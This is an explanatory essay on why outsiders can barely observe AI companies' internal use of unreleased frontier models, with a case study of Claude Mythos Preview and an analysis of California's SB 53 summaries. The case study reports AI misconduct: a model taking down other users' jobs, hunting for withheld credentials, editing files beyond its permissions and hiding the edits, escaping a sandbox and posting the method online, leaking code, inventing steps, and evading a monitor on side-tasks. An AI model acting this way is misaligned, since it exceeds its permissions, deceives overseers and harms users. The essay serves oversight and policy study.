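# Why internal deployment of frontier models resists outside observation

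## What internal deployment is and why it leaves few outside signs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their staff have usually worked with a new model for some time before its public release, writing code with it, running experiments with it and leaving copies of it to work through long tasks unattended. Internal deployment, or internal use, means using a company's own model for real work inside the company. External deployment means making the model available to customers, partners or the public.

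Developers have their models for varying lengths of time before the public does, and outsiders seldom learn how long. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on internal deployment from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The public figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is how long an outside tester had access, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

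Some models are never released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that staff are arguing over whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

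### Where the lines run

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that the system must be working, performing tasks and generating value. This requirement separates deployment from training, in which engineers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and from testing, in which they measure what it can do. For example, a model taking a coding exam is being tested, but it is deployed when it repairs the company's software.

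A model can be in use and in development during the same hour of work. Suppose it runs experiments to help design its successor. The company relies on the results, so the model is in use, but engineers are also watching for faults and adjusting it, so it is still in development. A company can go from testing a model to depending on it over weeks, and Kwon and Casper doubt that any single moment in that shift has to count as "deployment".

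A definition that requires a model to be used "exclusively" inside the company excludes a publicly sold model that also writes its maker's training code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines internal deployment as the use of any model for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. The paper uses a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that nobody outside the company can use. Delaney and colleagues use an intermediate definition, which counts a released model when the company runs it with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get.

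The wider definitions are better for most purposes. Under the exclusive one, a model's use inside the company would stop being a concern on release day, even though that use had not changed. Unreleased models are still harder for outsiders to study, because outsiders cannot buy even a restricted version to test.

### What differs inside the company

The maker of a released model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and limits and logs what customers can do. Internally, the company may run a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because the users are employees and refusals get in the way of their research. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on its maker's servers, an internal research system might read the private codebase, write experimental code and start training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite its system prompt,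 the standing instructions that precede every request, or connect several models so that one assigns work to the others.

Outsiders mostly don't know what permissions any one company gives its internal systems. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they had no public evidence of what those permissions are, and they called their comparison speculative. Much of what has been published about them is inferred from what the work would require. That inference is strong for AI development, because a model cannot do much towards building its successor without code to read and computers to run experiments on.

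Companies openly pursue the use of models to develop new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which models help researchers build a more capable model, which then joins the research. A fault or deliberate sabotage could pass from one model to the next in the same way. Kwon and Casper argue that the loop also matters to people who never use an internal system, because choices about internal use determine which products the public gets later and how soon.

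Merely possessing a powerful AI model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who are not customers. This argument goes back to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short essay of January 2025 from an organisation that tests frontier models. Thieves may copy the weights, or an employee may use the model for private ends. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's computers. Product regulation mostly assumes that danger begins at the point of sale. Regulators crash-test cars, for example, because a car's main danger is to the people who buy it. A safety test just before an AI model's release cannot prevent misuse or misbehaviour in the months before the test.

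A company can end harmful use of a model by switching it off, but once it has trained the weights, somebody can steal them whether or not the model is in use. METR thought testing before release was necessary to stop outsiders from misusing models, but argued that it starts too late. In January 2025 most of this was still a forecast. By November 2026 Mills could attribute some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

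### Why so little of this shows from outside

When a company releases a model, outsiders can examine it without the company's permission. Users complain and post its strangest answers, researchers run experiments, rivals compare it with their own products, and journalists write about all of this. If the company has described the model wrongly, some of these people will notice. Releases also usually come with a system card, the developer's account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards, so outsiders have claims to check.

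Internal deployment leaves few outside signs because the people who handle the model work for the company or under contract to it. Kwon and Casper conclude that information flows only outward from the company, and only when the company chooses to release it.

Some signs do get out. Employees talk, as Mills's sources did, and companies like to publicize their achievements, as with the Riemann proof. Such signs usually show that a strong model exists, but they reveal much less about which systems it can reach, how many copies are running or what its overseers have caught it doing. Outsiders also cannot rerun anything themselves, so they depend on what an executive or leaker chooses to mention.

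Internal models are also harder to track because they can change continuously. Customers build software on a public model and want it to stay the same, so its maker releases versions on distinct dates. Inside the company, engineers can at any time train the model further on company code, give it new tools or split it into variants for different teams. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be substantially more capable, though the company could honestly describe each change as too small to report. Even an accurate report can therefore describe a model that no longer exists in that form, and an outsider who wants to ask about a particular version may have no name or number for it.

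A regulator could in principle learn about internal deployment by demanding documents, but Kwon and Casper find that the process is circular. Ordinarily a regulator establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, then judges whether the company has complied. For internal AI, jurisdiction depends on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, and what the company does with it. The company holds all of those facts, and the regulator must establish jurisdiction before it can compel the company to disclose them.

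Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights. That is about as much access as possible, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans non-compliant deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover internal use. A company could run a powerful system in-house for years, in breach of its duty to take part, and Kwon and Casper see no way for the government to find out unless a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the system.

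Officials in Washington don't need a legal order to learn that a well-known company like OpenAI trains frontier models, but they don't know which models it has or what those models are doing. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, which gives officials a list of companies but not of their models. California's SB 53 asks for information closer to what officials lack, in confidential summaries that the companies write themselves. In 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, called the same weakness in federal policy the "undisclosed-models loophole". Its example is a successor to Mythos, from a well-known developer, that by some reports finished training in late June and faced no export controls.

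### The case for secrecy

Companies withhold both models and facts about models, and the reasons are not the same.

Companies keep models internal mainly for commercial reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping models internal, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that selling them would speed up competitors. Ten researchers mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers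 cannot run the company's own experiments. Six mentioned the spread of capabilities, for instance through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Other interviewees expected commercial pressure to favor release. In ten interviews, interviewees said that companies must show investors growing revenue, which means selling their best models. The sample is small and not random (the researchers invited 182 people), so the reasons matter more than the proportions. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), a podcaster's essay from December 2026, gives reasons to expect that companies will keep their models secret. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces, legal questions and arrangements with cloud partners, which slows a company that is racing to use its models to build better ones. As progress speeds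 up, the same delay of a few months also hides a larger difference in ability between internal and public models.

A company that keeps a model internal could still describe it, but it has better reasons than embarrassment not to. Its methods of building and evaluating models are trade secrets that cost a great deal to develop. Rivals who hear about a new training run learn what is coming well before release, and a figure for how much computing goes to internal research reveals strategy. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, concede that publishing such a figure could also harm the public. Rivals who learn that a competitor has moved its chips to automated research may feel they have to do the same.

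Security is another argument for secrecy. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney describe internal models as prime targets for theft by hostile states and judge the industry's defences probably inadequate. That gives companies some reason not to reveal what they have, and METR grants that hiding a model's existence or abilities offers some protection, though probably least against foreign intelligence services, which are best able to find out anyway. Details of monitoring are more clearly sensitive, because an account of how a company watches its staff and models would help a dishonest employee, and perhaps a misbehaving model that read it. Another worry is that a company required to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look too hard.

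Together, these are serious arguments against publication, but they are much weaker against telling a regulator or an independent reviewer in confidence, as Charnock and colleagues propose for the sensitive details. Kwon and Casper accept that secrets handed to a government may still escape through a security breach or a public-records law, and an agency holding the files of every leading developer would itself attract attackers. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality also cannot remove the reputational risk that the regulator will dislike what it reads. That gives companies a reason for silence, but the public has no reason to respect it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

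### Nuclear plants, drug trials and chemicals

Regulators in other dangerous industries can see confidential information before a product reaches customers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper cite both to show that the lack of outside visibility is a choice, and that confidentiality rules can protect commercial secrets while officials check the facts.

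Drug and nuclear regulation are persuasive evidence that outside oversight can be done, but they are imperfect models for AI. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, whereas an AI company that profits from using a model in-house may never need anyone's approval. A nuclear plant stays in one place, and its inspectors know which quantities to measure. An inspector at an AI company would be examining software that can change overnight, with far less agreement about which measurements indicate danger.

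Chemical regulation is a closer parallel to internal deployment, but a less reassuring one. Apollo Research concludes that chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation strictly control dangerous products before, or regardless of, their release. The evidence in its own primer is more mixed. Under US rules, a manufacturer that makes small quantities of a new substance solely for research need not notify the Environmental Protection Agency. It assesses the health risks itself, from information it already has, and warns the people who may be exposed. The manufacturer needs the agency's approval to try the substance on a test market, and its application must state the maximum quantity and number of people exposed.

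The chemical industry also relies on companies to judge the risks of their own in-house research. This is tolerable because the quantities are small and the research is separate from commercial use. Neither condition holds for a frontier model. Its owner can run thousands of copies at once, and research may be its most valuable commercial use.

The rules for dangerous pathogens fit better, since US law requires a laboratory to register before it may possess certain agents and to submit plans for security, safety and accidents. This addresses METR's concern about weights that are dangerous simply because they exist. But the registry covers a list of named organisms, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, whose dangers scientists already know. No such list exists for models, and Stix and colleagues think developers probably discover much of what a new model can do by using it.

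## Claude Mythos Preview: what outsiders knew before the announcement

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before the public heard of it, and the company later disclosed when that use began. The model is an unusually good test case because readers can compare what outsiders knew on a given day with what was happening inside the company.

### From first use to limited release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model dates its first widespread internal use to 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card with the announcement on 7 April, 42 days later. Delaney and colleagues used the same two dates, so their count of "at least six weeks" is correct, and "at least" is fair because a small group of testers had the model before 24 February. People outside Anthropic also had access for part of that time. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026),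 says that many of the company's partners had already been using the model "for several weeks".

In late February outsiders had no sign of any of this. Anthropic published a Risk Report that month assessing the danger from its models as a whole, and the report says that such reports cover all of the company's models at the time of publication. The most capable model in it was Claude Opus 4.6, which customers could already buy. Anthropic may have finished the report before staff got the new model. Even so, a careful reader in early March would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was the strongest model the company was using.

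News of Mythos got out by accident on 26 March. Anthropic had left a draft blog post where anyone could read it, because of human error and a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, which discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. The draft described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by 5% to 11% after Fortune broke the story.

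Rivals and investors now knew that the model existed and roughly what it was good at, but they could easily have mistaken its status. Fortune described it as a model that Anthropic was developing and testing, when staff had already been using it in their ordinary work for a month.

Nolan cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned senior US government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely this year. Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior officials, including some at the federal cybersecurity agency and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for security risks. Both accounts cover what the model could do to other people's computers, but not what it had been doing on Anthropic's own.

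Anthropic also offered to help the US government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether anyone had accepted. Relations were poor because the government had tried to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge had blocked the move. In the system card, Anthropic thanks unnamed government organisations for testing the model. Some may have been foreign, since Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions briefings in Britain as well as the United States.

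On 7 April Anthropic named eleven launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited all of them to security work. It had no plans for a general release. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Google, which makes the competing Gemini models, was a launch partner, so a direct rival could work with Mythos Preview when most independent researchers could not.

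### What Anthropic disclosed afterwards

Anthropic described the internal use in the system card and in a companion document, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger of the model acting against the company's wishes. Staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data, research, training other models and security work. They often left it to work alone, sometimes on tasks that lasted a day. It had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concedes that it had the opportunity to do most of the things the company worries about, which include planting hidden flaws in code and corrupting the training data of later models.

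Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic also asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and Anthropic suspects that this person would have changed their answer if the company had discussed the question with them.

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that the company, for the first time, held a model back for a 24-hour review. Only a small group could use it while teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, tested whether the model would underperform on purpose, and tried to talk it into stealing its own weights, which it refused to do even under pressure.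 The reviewers also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor detecting them, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

The review missed the worst behaviour, which became apparent only once staff were using the model. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents", nearly all with versions earlier than the one it announced. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single job, it took down every user's evaluation jobs of a certain kind. Others searched computer memory for passwords and keys that staff had deliberately withheld. Another found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history.

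In a test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out through an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. On another occasion, it published internal code on a public page, though the employee using it had wanted the code kept private. Outsiders could have found these traces online, but they would have had little reason to connect them with an unannounced model.

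Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. It explains that the review was a poor guide because the worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests could not imitate well. Limiting access to a few testers also limited the variety of work the model was given. A longer review of the same kind might not have helped much, since the problems came up in the sort of use that was meant to come after the review.

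This account is frank and includes much that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. What it lacks is mostly numbers. Anthropic gives no dates for the incidents, and its description of how staff used the model does not include the number of users or of copies running at once. It reports many problems as rates. For example, its monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, but that passage does not give the total number of responses. There could have been up to a thousand attempts in ten million responses, or up to a hundred thousand in a billion.

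The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is even thinner, though this is where outsiders most need help. Anthropic measured its models' progress across many benchmarks and found that the pace had increased with Mythos Preview, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where it divided the period. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributes the gains to human researchers. It calls this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. It gave some outside reviewers more detail, but everyone else has to take its word for a conclusion that Anthropic itself holds with less confidence than for any earlier model.

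Publication also depended on the model being released to someone outside Anthropic. The company's policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. If the company had kept Mythos Preview fully internal, that requirement would not have applied, and outsiders would have had to wait for the next periodic report. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

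### Leaks, staff and published results

Most unreleased models come to light with no such document. Companies reveal some of them by publishing what they have achieved. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) pointed to an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. In spring 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #162*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that an internal OpenAI model had solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He added that Anthropic had so far chosen not to advertise its unreleased models in this way. During the month before the leak, an outsider who followed such results would have heard about OpenAI's hidden models but not Anthropic's. That changed later in the year with the Riemann proof.

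A proof is excellent evidence of a model's mathematical ability because any competent reader can check the steps without trusting the company that supplies it. But the reader learns almost nothing from it about how the company runs the model. One company could keep its model on a sealed computer with staff reading every line of its reasoning, another could let its model run freely on company servers overnight, and both could publish the same proof. A published result is also a single success that the company has picked from a number of attempts it need not disclose, and its date shows only that the model existed by then.

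Leaks give outsiders a haphazard view of internal models. In July 2025 a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Delaney and Acharya. That gave outsiders a rough idea of how many models a company may keep in-house, but not of what xAI was using them for. Sometimes only the person who takes the information learns it, as in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models.

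Employees are better placed, since they can see how colleagues use a model and whether anyone checks its work, but they can also be honestly mistaken. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of internal use, people claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method a person had specified. If one of those employees had spoken to a journalist in March, the story would have been exaggerated, even though it was honest and well sourced. An outsider could not have resolved this by asking Anthropic, because the company has an interest in the more modest version.

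### Whether anyone was watching the models

Outsiders find it harder to tell how closely companies supervise their own models than what the models can do. Adler (2025), who writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, reviewed the public record in April 2025 and concluded in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies' internal use seemed to be largely unmonitored, although models were already writing security-critical code and analysing safety test results. Adler suggested that outsiders should assume a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise. Adler wanted companies at least to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on anything worrying. Later, companies would probably need systems that could step in while a model was working.

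The review could establish only what companies had said, and a company might have monitored its models well without mentioning it. Adler's presumption still makes sense, because a company with good monitoring can easily say so, and one without it has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Since then at least two companies have spoken up. OpenAI has described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. The trade site IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, along with others they might have missed. This is somewhat reassuring,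 but the comparison covers only problems that employees noticed, so it would miss an agent that fooled both them and the monitor.

Anthropic says that an older Claude model reads records of internal sessions after the fact and passes the most worrying to researchers. The company says this monitoring covers most but not all of its agents' work. It withheld some details, partly so that future models would not learn them from their training data. The system caught several of the most important incidents with Mythos Preview, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It also flagged two occasions when Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a later filter kept both from reaching the researchers.

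This is real progress compared with the silence Adler found, and Anthropic's account is stronger because an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. But both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither OpenAI's coding sessions nor Anthropic's monitored traffic includes everything a model does in-house. Anthropic says its system does not cover most evaluations, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July.

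## California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk

Anthropic decided most of what the public would learn about its internal use of Mythos Preview. Since January 2026, California has given the largest developers less freedom over what they tell the state. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires them to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including models they never release. The requirement is a single sentence, section 22757.12(d), and it achieves less than it seems to because so much depends on documents and decisions that the companies control.

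### Who has to file

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes the duty on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the 10^26, so a company cannot avoid the duty by training a smaller model and then building it up. A laboratory that belongs to a corporate group counts the whole group's revenue.

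The revenue test works better for companies that sell their models than for companies that don't. A start-up could raise billions from investors, spend the money on training and keep the resulting model in-house. With no sales, it would owe Cal OES no summaries, however capable the model was. Business groups attacked the test for a related reason. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, includes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. They argued that small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They had raised the same concern about an earlier bill, and noted that it was shared by an expert working group Governor Gavin Newsom had since convened to advise the state.

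As Kwon and Casper point out, California, unlike New York, does not require developers to register. Officials may therefore not notice when a little-known company trains its first model above the threshold. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because it told the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them.

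SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### What a summary has to contain

Developers must send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evading its developer's or user's control. Most of the trouble Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, such as one version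 taking down other people's evaluation jobs, was far below that scale. A company might discuss such episodes as warning signs, but it could probably write a lawful summary that left them out.

The word "any" helps the state in one respect because, read naturally, it means a company that has made five assessments cannot send only the most flattering one. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview would probably have counted as an assessment.

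But the sentence does not itself require a company to make an assessment. That requirement comes indirectly, from the safety framework that every large developer must publish and follow. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Legislature set no minimum standard for the approach, so each company decides in its framework which internal models to assess, how often and by what method, and then summarises the resulting assessments. This slightly penalises careful developers, because one that promises a full assessment of every new internal model has more to report, and more ways to break the law, than one that promises only an occasional look.

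Frameworks must also cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Nobody has defined "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the Legislature left open whether it refers to how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how deeply they have built it into their work, or how far the company relies on the results. A company could reasonably say that a model used by 50 researchers is still in testing, and say the same a month later when 500 use it. The sentence about summaries does not include the word, so an assessment of a lightly used model still has to go to Cal OES. But the word affects whether a review happens at all before staff start relying on the model.

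SB 53 is much more specific about other documents than about the internal-use summary. A report of a critical safety incident, one of four kinds of serious event defined in the law, must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The public report that comes with a released model has a longer list of required contents. The law lists no required contents for the internal-use summary, so a company can leave out the model's name, how many people or automated agents use it, and what it can reach on the company's computers. An official reading a summary might not be able to tell whether it was about a new model or last year's.

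The first of two further gaps concerns theft. METR worried that somebody could steal a model's weights whether or not anyone was using the model. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model, and frameworks must describe how the company protects unreleased weights. The summaries, however, cover only risk "resulting from internal use". Read literally, that wording would not require a company to mention the possible theft of a model it had trained but not yet used.

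The other gap concerns changes to a model. A company must explain in its framework how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures, but this requirement covers only the public reports that accompany a release. Kwon and Casper object that companies set their own criteria for what counts as a significant change. The law is weaker still on purely internal changes, for which companies do not have to set any criteria.

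Companies must file the summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate to Cal OES in writing. The Legislature did not say what makes a schedule reasonable, and the agency has no express power to reject one. A company might argue that twice a year is reasonable because it assesses its models twice a year. Commentators usually call the summaries quarterly, but that is only the default.

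### Who may read the summaries and who can act on them

Cal OES must protect the summaries from unauthorised access and restrict them to people with a specific need to know their contents. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or researcher cannot obtain them by request.

SB 53 largely leaves Cal OES to decide what to do with the summaries it receives. The law requires Cal OES to review critical safety incident reports from developers, and allows it to pass on those reports, and reports from whistleblowers, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. None of these provisions mentions the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must provide a way to submit the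 summaries and must keep them safe, but it has no express duty to read them.

Kwon and Casper interpret the sharing power more broadly, writing in their discussion of the summaries that the Attorney General or Cal OES may transmit "reports" to other parts of government. The narrower interpretation fits the wording better. The drafters named incident reports and whistleblower reports in the sharing provision, then added the internal-use assessments to that list in the next provision, on public records, so the earlier omission seems deliberate. Still, Kwon and Casper may be right in practice, because the Legislature asked for a liberal construction of the act and an official in another agency might well have a "specific need to know".

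A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a compliant summary, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. On the narrow reading, the Attorney General may never see the summaries, which go to an agency that cannot bring a case.

Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company would more likely fear the lawsuit itself, which would be public and let the state's lawyers demand internal documents. But the Attorney General needs some reason to suspect a violation before suing.

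### How a public duty became a confidential one

The summaries were originally meant to be public. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and created a state board for frontier models. He then convened the working group, whose final report in June 2025 recommended a policy of "trust but verify". On 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Wiener's office, announced that SB 53 would turn those ideas into law.

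That version of the bill required a large developer to publish on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, not only a summary. The company could redact trade secrets and security details, but it had to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. It also had to state in its published safety protocol, in days, how often it would report, so anyone could have checked the website on the due date to see whether it had.

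The same Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis, prepared for a hearing on 16 July, shows that legislators strengthened the bill. They added yearly independent audits from 2030 and gave auditors access to whatever they reasonably needed. They also required companies to report when a model first reached one of the company's own danger thresholds. The state would have been told within 15 days about a dangerous new capability in an internal model, even if it had caused no harm. The committee justified requiring disclosure of internal use by arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and that both the public and officials should be able to prepare for them.

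Amendments on 5 September removed much of this. They replaced public assessments with confidential summaries sent to Cal OES, and dropped the audits, the reporting of newly crossed thresholds and several less noticeable provisions. The earlier text required a company to explain when changes to a model would lead it to "conduct additional assessments", but the final text does not. The five-year record-keeping rule no longer applies to internal-use assessments, because it covers only material that a company redacts from published documents. The July bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the law, but the final one sends them to Cal OES.

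The committee says the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) says in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press report, that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. Both accounts can be true. The committee's September analysis notes that the amendments had gone into print late the week before, and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

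The maximum penalty also fell, from $10 million to $1 million, but on paper a company that simply doesn't send its summary now risks a larger penalty than it would have under the July amendments. Under those amendments, only a repeated, knowing violation that put lives at risk could have cost $10 million. An accidental late filing that endangered nobody would have cost at most $10,000, and for a first offence the company would have had 30 days to correct it. A deliberate but harmless failure to file would have cost at most $100,000. The final law replaced these tiers with a single ceiling and dropped the grace period. The business groups complained that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error.

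The same groups said that reporting every three months was unnecessary, and that without "ironclad safeguards" at Cal OES the filings might reach criminals or foreign adversaries. Anthropic supported the amended bill, including the confidential summaries. It argued in its letter that companies with increasingly powerful models might otherwise cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits public access to official records. The Legislature justified keeping the summaries confidential by saying they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold some details, such as an unfixed way for a model to avoid monitoring, but a poor reason to withhold everything. Publishing which companies had filed, when they filed, and how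 many models their summaries covered would endanger nobody. The Legislature gave the same justification for keeping incident reports and whistleblower reports confidential, yet it ordered annual anonymised reports on both.

### One model from January to June

Suppose a large developer finishes testing a model in January and gives it to its staff. The company judges the risk that the model will sabotage the company's research to be low, mainly because a person has to approve every change the model makes to the company's code. In February, engineers train the model further on that code. Staff find the approvals tedious, so the company lets the model run experiments and edit some files without approval. The company sends its summary to Cal OES at the end of March and releases the model in June.

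| Month | Company | Cal OES | Attorney General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: staff start using the model | Has its own test results and usage records | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| February: more training, fewer approvals | Knows about the changes, but may not have reassessed the risk | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| March: summary filed | Knows how the January and February versions differ | The company's summary of its January assessment | Nothing, unless Cal OES shares the summary | Nothing, not even that a summary exists |
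| June: release | Knows the model's whole history | The March summary, the public report and perhaps a second summary | The public report | The release date, and the company's account of its risk assessments |

By March the main reason for the January conclusion no longer holds. Kwon and Casper compare regular summaries of such a model to snapshots of a moving target. If the company knew that the approvals had been essential and still reported a low risk without mentioning that they were gone, its statement was probably misleading and therefore illegal. If managers sincerely thought the change was minor, the law protects them, because it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Cal OES would receive the same reassuring paragraph either way. It could ask the company questions, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying assessment.

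The March row also depends on the company's choice of schedule. If the company had filed every six months, the first summary would have arrived around the time of the release. Outside testers might have had the model in May, but the company would still have owed the public nothing, because the law does not count giving a model to others mainly for evaluation as deployment.

In June the company must publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. The report has to give the release date, but not when staff started using the model or how they used it. The company could volunteer these facts, as Anthropic did when it gave 24 February as the date internal use of Mythos Preview began. The June report may also describe a model with customer safeguards that the internal version never had. If the company had kept the model in-house,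 there would have been no June report and nothing in the public column.

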